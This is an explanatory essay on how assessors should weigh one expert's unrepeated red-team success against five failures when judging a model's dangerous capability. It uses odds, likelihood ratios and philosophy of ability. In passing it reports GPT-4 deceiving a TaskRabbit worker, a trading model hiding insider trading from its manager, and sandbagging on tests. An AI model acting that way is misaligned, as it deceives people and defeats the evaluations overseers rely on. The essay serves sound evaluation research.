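# Weighing one expert's unrepeated success as evidence of a dangerous AI capability

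## What is at issue when one expert succeeds once and nobody can repeat it?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a defended computer network. The results can have major consequences because many developers have promised in advance to act on them. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer, regulator or treaty requires safeguards or restrictions. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and these frameworks commonly contain such thresholds. They take an if-then form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological,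 radiological or nuclear weapons. If testers find that ability, the developer adds security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, names three main methods for establishing whether a model has a dangerous capability: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and trials that measure what people can do with the model's help. The typical automated test is a benchmark, which gives every model the same tasks and scores them the same way. An expert red-teamer acts as an adversary, changing approach after each reply to find what works on that particular model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that automated tests run quickly but often miss part of what a model can do, while expert work takes longer and reaches more complex scenarios. Red-teaming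 results are also harder to compare. Bengio and colleagues note that they depend on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools, and that researchers have questioned whether the method gives reproducible results.

*Elicitation* is everything a tester does to get a model to show what it can do, including prompts, tools, hints, repeated sampling and further training. A *campaign* is one tester's whole connected effort on one task, and it counts as a single trial however many prompts it contains. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that when an expert chooses each of a hundred prompts in light of the last reply, the prompts are not independent tests, and counting them as if they were inflates the evidence a hundredfold.

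Even the same tester typing the same words may get a different answer the second time. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible continuations only 20 tokens long. One different pick early on can lead a model that uses tools to take quite different actions. Switching off the random picking does not remove all the variation. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies as the main cause. A blog post, *the hidden math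 bug that makes ai unpredictable*, describes one of the lab's tests, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. Some failure to repeat is therefore normal, and how much it should worry anyone depends on how often a real ability should appear.

### The hypothetical case

Suppose assessors want to know whether a developer's new model has a particular dangerous capability, and before any testing they put the chance at 10%. One expert then reports a single complete success on a harmless stand-in task, used because the dangerous task itself would be unsafe to run. Five other experts each run a campaign on the same task with the same model, and all five fail. The first expert has only one success, so the assessors have neither *repetition* (the same tester succeeding again) nor *reproduction* (an independent tester succeeding).

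Some will call the single success an existence proof. The model completed the task, so it can complete the task, however many later attempts fail. Five failures are to be expected if the ability is real but hard to reach. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe, a remark that Zhang quotes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) build the same asymmetry into Google DeepMind's approach. If the company's own testers manage to cause harm on a proxy task, the company needs stronger safeguards. If they fail, that supports only what Shah and colleagues call a naive argument for safety, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. An attacker who can make fifty attempts may also need only one to work.

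The other camp will call the success noise. The assessors have only one person's report that the model succeeded. Experts can misjudge answers, and they can give a model more of the solution than they realize. With enough people making enough attempts, someone will record a fluke. In this case, five people of similar skill tried to reproduce the success and failed, and the assessors had thought the capability unlikely to begin with. Kaur states the argument formally: a test is informative to the extent that its results differ between dangerous and safe models. If a tester's methods would produce an apparent success on either kind of model, that success is not evidence of danger, however alarming the transcript.

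Both camps are partly right, but Krueger's asymmetry supports the first less than it seems to. A test can show that a system is dangerous only if its result is correct, and here the correctness of the result is in dispute. Kaur also treats a reproduced harmful output as strong evidence that a model is capable under some elicitation procedure, and gives a null result almost no weight against that, but the hypothetical expert's output has not been reproduced.

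### Can it, how often, and for whom?

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same evidence to defend different claims. The *existence claim* is that the model can produce the result under some conditions. The *rate claim* is that it does so with at least a stated frequency under stated conditions. The *uplift claim* is that people of a stated skill level achieve more with the model than without it.

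One genuine success is enough to establish that the system can perform the task in some conditions, so the expert's supporters tend to argue about existence. But that claim is limited. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, *in specific conditions*, and those conditions could be an hour of ordinary typing or three weeks of work by one of a handful of people in the world.

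The evidence for the rate claim is much weaker. One success in six campaigns is a rate of about 17%, but even if the report is true and the campaigns are independent, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 64%. This would also be a rate per expert campaign, not per answer. Kaur shows how easily such rates get confused with an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response its judges rated more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not per response. Kaur also argues that a harm rate never depends on the model alone, because changing the elicitation, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker or the sampling changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

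The case lacks the comparison needed to support a claim of uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for at least three groups in any uplift study: people working without the model but with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Uplift is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model didn't help. Red-team exercises rarely include a baseline of people working without the model, and they tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could have acted on it. The hypothetical expert might have been able to finish the task unaided, in which case the uplift for that expert may be zero even though the model did perform the task once. Nobody in the case has tested how much the model would help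 a novice.

Claims about whether a model can do something, how often it does it, and whether it lets amateurs do it are easily confused. Suppose an expert says a model can do something dangerous, and the developer answers that it hardly ever does. That answer is about the rate, and the expert's claim can still be true. If a newspaper then reports that amateurs can now do it, the newspaper is making a claim about uplift that neither the expert nor the developer made. The confusion matters in practice because some safety thresholds are based on capability and others on uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold as uplift-based and OpenAI's as capability-based, and notes that the same ability in a model can meet OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's.

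### Odds and likelihood ratios

Working in odds makes it easier to say how much the report should change the assessors' view. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

Take a smoke alarm. Suppose a kitchen catches fire on one evening in 1,000, so that before any alarm the odds of a fire are 1 to 999. These are the *prior odds*. Suppose also that the alarm sounds on 95% of evenings with a fire and, thanks to burnt toast, on 1% of evenings without one. The alarm goes off. That is 95 times more probable if there is a fire than if there isn't, and 95 is the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence. The rule for updating is a multiplication:

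posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *posterior odds*, meaning the odds after taking the evidence into account, are 95 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. The evidence was strong, but toast is still more likely than a fire because fires are so rare. Silence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5% divided by 99%, or about 0.05, which cuts the odds of a fire roughly twentyfold.

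Red-teaming has counterparts to these quantities. The *detection rate*, q, is the probability that a campaign reports success if the model has the capability. The *false-positive rate*, ε, is the probability that it reports success if the model lacks the capability. A reported success has a likelihood ratio of q/ε, and a reported failure has (1 − q)/(1 − ε). To measure q, testers need to run their procedure on a *positive control*, a model that certainly has the capability, and count how often they find it. For the alarm, a smouldering match would be a positive control. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate they measure with them.

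The assessors in the case start at odds of 1 to 9, so they need a combined likelihood ratio of 9 to reach even odds and 81 to reach a 90% probability. If the six campaigns are independent, the combined ratio is the product of one success ratio and five failure ratios. The right values for these ratios depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is only that the model can do the task on some rare occasion, even a good campaign will usually miss it, so q is small and five failures are only weak evidence against the claim. If the claim is that a competent expert can usually get the result, q is high and the same failures are strong evidence against it. People who disagree about the case may just be assuming different values of q.

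To decide what to do, the assessors also need the *loss ratio*, L, which is the loss from missing a real danger divided by the loss from restricting a safe model. Kaur derives the rule that release is justified only when the posterior odds of danger are no higher than 1/L. The rule also applies to the kitchen. If staying in a burning house is a hundred times as bad as going outside when there is no fire, people should leave whenever the odds of a fire exceed 1 to 100. Odds of 95 to 999 are well above that, so they should leave even though there is probably no fire.

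### Failed attempts and missing attempts

"No other team has confirmed the finding" can describe two very different situations. In the hypothetical case, five experts had the model, attempted the task and failed. Each failure has a likelihood ratio below 1, so long as the procedure is more likely to detect a capability that is real than to report one that isn't. If the developer had instead refused the five experts access, the lack of confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they couldn't have confirmed the finding whether or not the capability was real. The assessors would then have one reported success and no failures to weigh against it.

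In this field, a success may be unrepeated because nobody else has tried to repeat it. Companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, and Anterola and colleagues argue that outsiders therefore struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many red-team campaigns are private and end in a summary too short for anyone to reproduce the work. A developer that controls access to the model also controls how many people can try to reproduce a result and fail, which is awkward if it later cites the lack of confirmation as a reason to do nothing.

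Failures to repeat the success count for less, though still for something, when the other experts lacked something the first expert had. A provider may replace a model with a newer version under the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns, so five experts could work hard and fail without knowing they had a different model. Others might have the right model but half as much time, or lack a tool that the first expert used.

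## Does one success prove that the model has the capability?

Even if the model completed the stand-in task, and the first expert neither misjudged the result nor gave the answer away, people can still disagree about whether the model *can* do the task, because "can" has more than one meaning. Philosophers have debated those meanings for decades, mostly with humans in mind, and much of the debate also applies to models.

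### The darts player who hit the bull once

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't do it again. Kenny held that this player doesn't have the ability to hit the bull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that Kenny was attacking the principle that anyone who does something is able to do it. Whatever has happened was possible, which makes the principle sound obvious, but Kenny thought that ability requires more than possibility.

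Another philosopher, Alfred Mele, accepts the principle for a weak sense of ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the *simple* ability to roll one. An *intentional* ability also requires some control over the result, which nobody has with a fair die. The darts player had the simple ability to hit the bull but lacks the intentional one. Romy Jaster's 2020 account replaces the vague idea of control with a proportion. Put simply, people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. How high the proportion must be and which situations are relevant remain open questions, and both matter a great deal when the ability is dangerous.

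A failure doesn't settle the matter either. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is still able to sink putts like it. Many philosophers distinguish *general* from *specific* ability. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve right now. If the model in the hypothetical case needs a tool that only the first expert gave it, then in the other five experts' tests it was like the player without a racquet. Their failures would be good evidence about what the model could do in their set-ups but poor evidence about what it can do in general.

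A general ability can also be what Simon Kittle calls *local*, meaning that its owner can exercise it only in a small range of conditions. For example, a player might be able to serve only in still air on a well-kept court. So the first expert's supporters may be right that the model has a general ability, even if the sceptics are also right that hardly anyone will ever see it.

David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer explain this sort of disagreement by saying that the meaning of "can" depends on the conversation. Suppose a thief has taken Jane's bicycle. She can ride a bike if the topic is what she has learned, but not if the topic is how she will get home tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that it seems odd for Jane's abilities to depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. The objection matters less for someone drafting a capability threshold,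 who can write down which conditions count.

### When does a model have a capability?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply this debate to language models. They start with a deliberately naive test, on which a model has the capability if it succeeds on one question under one set of conditions, and lacks it if it fails. In the hypothetical case, the first expert's supporters rely on the inference from success, and the sceptics rely on the inference from failure. Harding and Sharadin think both inferences are wrong, and they draw three requirements from the errors: reliability, a distinction between competence and performance, and non-coincidence.

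Harding and Sharadin argue that the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores the user's input and picks each token at random, with equal probability for every token in its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer that a real language model gives. If a single success were enough to prove a capability, UNIFORM would have nearly every capability that a model can display in text, which Harding and Sharadin consider absurd.

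UNIFORM shows that one success can't be enough in principle, but it is less useful as a guide to real single successes. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible 20-token continuations, so UNIFORM has almost no chance of writing any particular one. The chance would still be negligible if a billion different answers would do. When a model completes a long task with many steps, something about the model must have made the right steps much more probable than they would be by chance. But a model can get a short answer right by luck. If it picks a whole number from 50 to 60 at random, it will be right about once in 11 attempts. How much a single success proves therefore depends heavily on how likely it was to happen by chance.

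Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference between competence and performance with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes more mistakes in a badly lit room, but he hasn't lost his skill. Similarly, a different prompt or method of picking tokens can change a model's score without changing the model. They identify the model with the core function that scores each possible next token, and count prompts, sampling methods and content filters as *background conditions*. If a perfect filter blocked every dangerous answer, the model would still have the capability, even though the filtered product lacked it. They treat a further-trained model as a new model, but accept that if a small amount of training brings out a capability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

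Combining reliability with this distinction gives what Harding and Sharadin call the *orthodox analysis*, which they think most people in machine learning hold. On this analysis, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it succeeds reliably across a range of suitable questions. This is more favorable to the first expert's claim than the naive test, because five failures under other conditions don't count against a set-up that works. But the expert has to show that the set-up works reliably, and one success can't show that. Even on this more permissive analysis, the first expert has found conditions that may work reliably but hasn't yet established the capability.

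Harding and Sharadin think the orthodox analysis is still too permissive, because a model can get the right answer without doing the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly outputs 57, but it hasn't added anything. The same is true of a model that is told to give a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to give 57. Real tests have this problem too. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of cause-and-effect problems, so a good score on it would not show that the model can reason about causes.

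An attacker wouldn't care whether a model worked out the answer to the dangerous task itself or remembered it. Harding and Sharadin accept that a model that works from memory has the ability in any setting where it is given only questions it has already seen. But the hypothetical expert's success was on a harmless stand-in. If the model had memorised a solution to the stand-in, it might still fail at the task that worries the assessors.

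Their own proposal adds a condition to the orthodox analysis. Roughly, a model has a capability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They don't mean that the model has intentions. A model counts as trying to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at adding, and they suggest a way to check:

1. Change the question so that the right answer changes. If 24 replaces 23, a model that is adding will answer 58, and a model that is obeying the instruction to output 57 will still answer 57.
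2. Change the wording so that the right answer stays the same. If "plus" replaces the plus sign, a model that is adding will still answer 57, and a model that is picking numbers at random will probably answer something else.

The evaluator throws out the answers that fail this check and counts how often the rest succeed. Harding and Sharadin admit that the check has limits, because some tasks are so specific that any change to the question makes it a different task, and behaviour alone may not show what the model is doing.

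The assessors in the hypothetical case could try this with variations on the stand-in task, but each variation needs another run. An unrepeated success covers only one version of the task, so it can't meet Harding and Sharadin's standard even if it is genuine.

Harding and Sharadin accept that, in one sense of "can", a model that has done a task once can do it. This is close to the sense in which the person with the die was able to roll a six. They think it is the wrong sense for evaluating capabilities because of UNIFORM. But they concede in a footnote that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, there may be reason for concern if the model does it in *any* situation. How much reliability to require therefore depends on the capability, a point that matters more here than in their paper.

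### A thousand attempts

How much that concession helps the first expert's supporters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a study of how training changes a model's reasoning, give the formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

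1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 95% in 3,000. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with one or a few attempts underestimate the real risk because attackers can automate thousands. Their method relies on a judge that marks each answer as a success or a failure.

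That judge matters because the 63% is only the chance that at least one of the 1,000 answers is good, and an attacker still has to find it. An attacker who can't tell good answers from bad ones and acts on one at random has a 1-in-1,000 chance of picking a good one, the same as with a single attempt. If checking an answer takes a day in a laboratory, checking all 1,000 one at a time takes nearly three years.

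The argument from many attempts is therefore strongest where a success is obvious and a failure wastes little time or effort. Someone trying combinations on a lock knows at once when it opens, but someone following a faulty laboratory procedure may find out only after weeks of work, and may not know which step was wrong. Even a rough check can help a great deal. If one answer in 1,000 is good on average, a check that accepts every good answer and 1% of the bad ones will reduce 1,000 answers to about 11, one of which is good on average. An expert may be able to make that check at a glance when a novice can't, which is one reason to distinguish what a model can do from what its users can do with it.

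The attempts also have to take little time and effort, so it matters whether an attempt is a single answer or a whole campaign. A program can request 1,000 answers in an afternoon, but no one is going to run 1,000 expert campaigns of several weeks each. If the success rate were 1 in 1,000 *per campaign*, the chance of seeing any success in the case's six campaigns would be only about 0.6%. The first expert's supporters therefore can't easily explain the five failures by saying that success is that rare. They would do better to argue that the first expert had found conditions in which the rate is much higher.

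### Scoring a model on its best attempt

*Pass@k* scoring is a standard way to give a model credit for occasional successes. The model gets k attempts at each task, and the task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests skills that an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computing power and setting up a working copy on a new machine. It uses pass@10. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and above 50% on the hardest versions of the tasks in nine families.

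A pass@10 score above 50% doesn't mean that a model is reliable. By the formula above, a task reaches 50% if each attempt has a 6.7% chance of success, and most people wouldn't call a model reliable at a task it fails 14 times out of 15. Ten attempts also reveal very little about rare abilities. If the model's success rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 1% chance that any of the ten will succeed.

Generous scoring suits the UK AI Security Institute's main aim, which is to rule the danger out. Ten failed attempts at an essential part of self-replication are better evidence that a model can't replicate than one failed attempt would be. The institute doesn't claim that passing every part would show that a model can replicate. The model might still be unable to put the parts together, and its success rate on each part would matter, because the rates multiply.

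Wang and colleagues show how sharply that multiplication lowers the success rate. If a task has five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole task 0.24% of the time, or about once in 400 attempts. An evaluator who sampled 128 answers would probably see no successes. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model will complete the task about 17% of the time, roughly 70 times as often.

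Assessors have good reason not to dismiss a rare success on a task with many steps. The model may already get every step right some of the time, and then a moderate improvement could make success common enough for users to see it every day. But the task may instead have one step the model can do only by luck, in which case better performance on the other steps won't help much. A single transcript doesn't show which is true, but assessors could find out by testing the steps separately, without reproducing the whole success.

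### Why many researchers distrust a single example

The strongest reason to dismiss an isolated success as noise comes from the history of research that relied on striking examples. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares current research on whether AI systems scheme against people to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The most famous ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her observers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings.

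The observers had not worked out how often such a combination would turn up by chance. A vocabulary of 132 signs allows 17,424 ordered pairs, and an animal that signs for years will produce many of them. If people write down only the pairs that impress them, their notes will look impressive even if the pairs arose by chance. Washoe did make those two signs, but she may have made them because she saw water and a bird.

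Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could use language. He recorded every interaction and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without knowing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew their money from the field.

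Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find the same weakness in a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and deceived the worker by claiming to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. The prompts and the transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher hinted. In another experiment, a model managing a pretend stock portfolio traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. The researchers treated this single example as an existence proof and said it couldn't show how likely the behaviour was. Summerfield and colleagues approve of such caveats but point out that other people later cite the results as stronger evidence than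 they are. They recommend publishing examples with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

Their criticism applies only partly to the hypothetical case. Scheming is largely a question of *propensity*, meaning what a model tends to do, so an anecdote is nearly useless as evidence of it without a count of how often the behaviour occurred. A single example is better evidence of a capability. The hypothetical expert also didn't pick the best moment from years of observation, and if the assessors set the task and the standard for success in advance, there was much less room for anyone to see a pattern in random behaviour. However, whether an ape can learn language is also a question about capability, and the people who trusted single examples got the answer wrong.

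Several papers from 2026 build stability into the definition of a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions, and says that the outcome of a single sample isn't one. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability "a reproducible property of model behavior". Their formal definition requires the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts to be well above a baseline and to hold under small changes in wording. By either definition, the hypothetical expert's single success doesn't show that the model has the capability.

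Wang and colleagues count a task as feasible for a model if each attempt has at least a 12.5% chance of success, or an average of one success in eight attempts. They say this threshold separates stable capability from "lucky guesses". They treat a chance below about 2.3% as practically zero, based on the statistical rule of thumb that if 128 attempts produce no success, the true rate is probably below 3/128. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts falls far below both thresholds. By their definition it is incapable of the task, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success has a 63% chance of getting one.

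These definitions suit the research they come from. Li and colleagues want to know which training data would fix a weakness, Balasubramanian and colleagues want to transfer skills from one model to another, and Wang and colleagues want to know whether training creates new skills. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use for any of these purposes, so they can ignore that success. Ignoring it could have serious consequences when people are assessing dangerous capabilities. Lewis and Kratzer would say that the two groups use "can" in different contexts and that neither is mistaken.

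The definitions also don't fully support the sceptics. Li and colleagues give the example of a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which doesn't show that a model is bad at mathematics because the cause could be an unstable run, an ambiguous question or software that misread the answer. Anyone who sets aside the one success because it is a single observation should be equally careful with each of the five failures. Five failures are stronger evidence than one, but the five experts may all have worked in conditions where the model couldn't succeed. Balasubramanian and colleagues also distinguish absent capabilities, which a model would need training to acquire, from latent ones, which the right prompt or a direct intervention on the model's internal workings can bring out. A model with a latent capability could fail for five experts and succeed for a sixth.

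A single genuine success therefore establishes only the weakest form of the existence claim, which is that the model had a probability above zero of producing the result in the conditions that the first expert created. It doesn't show that the model would succeed reliably in those conditions, or that it would succeed on the dangerous task that the stand-in represents. The only rate claim it supports is that the rate is above zero. The assessors would have to count attempts to support a figure such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 8. The success also doesn't establish the uplift claim, since the case still has no baseline of people working without the model.

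## When does one success outweigh many failures?

In the hypothetical case, five experts failed to repeat the first expert's success. The first expert's supporters argue that simply counting experts is wrong because a failure, unlike a success, proves almost nothing. Programmers made this argument long before large language models existed. It is good for some tests and poor for others, and the difference can be calculated.

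### From computer bugs to language models

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the argument its best-known form. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he describes a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying every pair would take 2^54 multiplications, or more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a tiny sample, which can't prove that the circuit is correct, though a single wrong product would prove that it is faulty. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

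He was exaggerating slightly. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives two exceptions. If a function accepts only a limited set of inputs, a tester can try them all. Even when that is impossible, the tests rule out bugs for the inputs tested. Neither exception helps much with a language model, which accepts almost any text and may answer the same text differently the next time.

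In July 2020, soon after OpenAI gave outsiders access to its model GPT-3, the writer Gwern adapted a slogan for other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed at something, Gwern could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked, and attributed the original failure to the user. A few days later, Gwern compared working with a half-good prompt to teaching a trick to a very clever cat, which does it perfectly once and then rolls over. Successes that wouldn't repeat were evidently normal with GPT-3.

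Dijkstra wanted a multiplication circuit to get every product right because it would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications over its lifetime, and nobody knew in advance which ones. The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities, since nobody knows which prompts an attacker will try.

In another respect, the comparison favors the sceptics. Dijkstra could treat one bug as proof because a bug is easy to confirm. If the circuit gives a wrong product, anyone can enter the same two numbers again and check the answer by hand. No similar check has confirmed the hypothetical expert's success.

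### Why a failure has more possible explanations

A model that can do a task may still fail it because the tester wrote a poor prompt, stopped too soon or supplied weak tools. Kaur also cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test, a behavior known as *sandbagging*.

Testing that stops too soon can miss a capability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the institute normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Someone who saw only the first results might have concluded that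 the model couldn't do the sixth task.

A model can also get stuck before it reaches the part of the task that matters. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a range designed around the computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions against concluding that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

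None of these explanations can account for a success that someone has checked. In many hacking tests, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text that it couldn't realistically guess, and a bad prompt or a small budget won't produce that text. Evaluators therefore often count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's model solved 19 of the 197 challenges in the firm's FrontierCyber suite by this measure.

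That rule is only as reliable as the checking. If the checking wrongly passed one attempt in 100, five attempts at each of 197 impossible challenges would produce about ten false solutions.

### How much a clean sheet is worth

Kaur quantifies the asymmetry in a single-author preprint from July 2026. Kaur works at a company's research lab, APIsec Research Labs. The mathematics is elementary, and Kaur does not claim it is new. Most of the harm rates are assumed rather than measured.

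Suppose a tester runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, and gets no harmful answers, a result called a *clean sheet*. If each prompt has a chance p of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of a clean sheet is (1 − p)^520. That falls to 5% when p is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. The *rule of three*, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer. Wang and colleagues used it to get their 3/128. The hypothetical case has too few campaigns for the shortcut, but the exact calculation shows that five failures, taken alone, rule out only success rates above 45%.

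If the true rate of harmful answers were at the 0.57% limit, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 99.7% chance of getting at least one. If a model gives a harmful answer to only one prompt in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding none. Kaur calculates that it would take nearly 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

Even these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks consist of families of paraphrases. If each family has ten members and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the value Kaur uses, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 274 independent ones. Finding no harmful answers to one kind of prompt also puts no limit on the harm that a different kind would elicit. Inferring what an expert could achieve in three weeks from the results of 520 stock prompts would require further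 argument.

To treat the clean sheet as evidence, the tester needs two rates to compare. Kaur compares a dangerous rate, p, with an acceptable rate half as high, because developers' safety reports most often claim to have cut a risk by 50%. For n prompts, the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

If exactly one prompt draws a harmful answer, which from the tester's point of view is a success, the likelihood ratio is

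2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^(n − 1)

The 2 comes from the success, because a harmful answer is twice as probable at the dangerous rate. The rest comes from the n − 1 failures. Kaur reports the results in *bits*, where one bit is a doubling or halving of the odds. Converted back into likelihood ratios, the results for 520 prompts are:

| Dangerous rate and acceptable rate | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
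|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the top row, the tester should expect about five harmful answers if the model is dangerous and two or three if it is acceptable. Getting none would be surprising either way, but much more so if the model is dangerous, so it cuts the odds of danger by a factor of about 14 (3.8 bits). Getting one also cuts the odds, by a factor of about seven (2.8 bits), because even an acceptable model would give more than one on average.

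In the bottom row, harmful answers are so rare that the dangerous model has a 95% chance of producing none, and the other model has a 97% chance. Seeing no harmful answers therefore lowers the odds that the model is the dangerous one by less than 3% (0.04 bits), while seeing one nearly doubles them (0.96 bits).

The two results are equally strong evidence at a rate between these extremes, which Kaur calls the *crossing rate*. For 520 prompts, it is 1.33 in 1,000. At that rate, finding no harmful answers divides the odds of danger by about 1.4, and a single harmful answer multiplies them by about 1.4. The harmful answer is stronger evidence if the dangerous rate is below the crossing rate, and finding none is stronger evidence if it is above. The crossing rate falls as the benchmark grows, to about 7 in a million for 100,000 prompts.

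One success outweighs the 519 failures that came with it when the combined ratio is above 1. For 520 prompts, this happens when the dangerous rate is below 2.67 in 1,000, which is twice the crossing rate. The two thresholds differ because the crossing rate compares two results that the tester might get, and no tester can get both from the same 520 prompts.

Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts it takes to halve the odds of danger: 138 if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, 1,386 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 13,862 if it is 1 in 10,000. A harmful answer doubles the odds, so it takes the same number of failures to cancel one success. Below a rate of about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean prompts wouldn't halve the odds, and Kaur thinks developers worried about harms that rare should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't say that any particular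 weapons risk is that rare, since the rates are largely unmeasured.

### One bit, or far more

In every row of the table, the success provides exactly one bit of evidence, however rare or frightening the harm. It doubles the odds in favor of p because the alternative is p/2. Under both hypotheses the model sometimes succeeds, and they differ only in how often. If the choice were between p and p/100, one success would multiply the odds by 100.

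With campaigns, too, one success and several failures can nearly cancel out. Suppose the assessors in the hypothetical case wanted to know whether experts succeed in one campaign in five or one in ten. The one success would double the odds of the higher rate, and the five failures would multiply them by about 0.55. Together the six campaigns have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so they barely change the odds.

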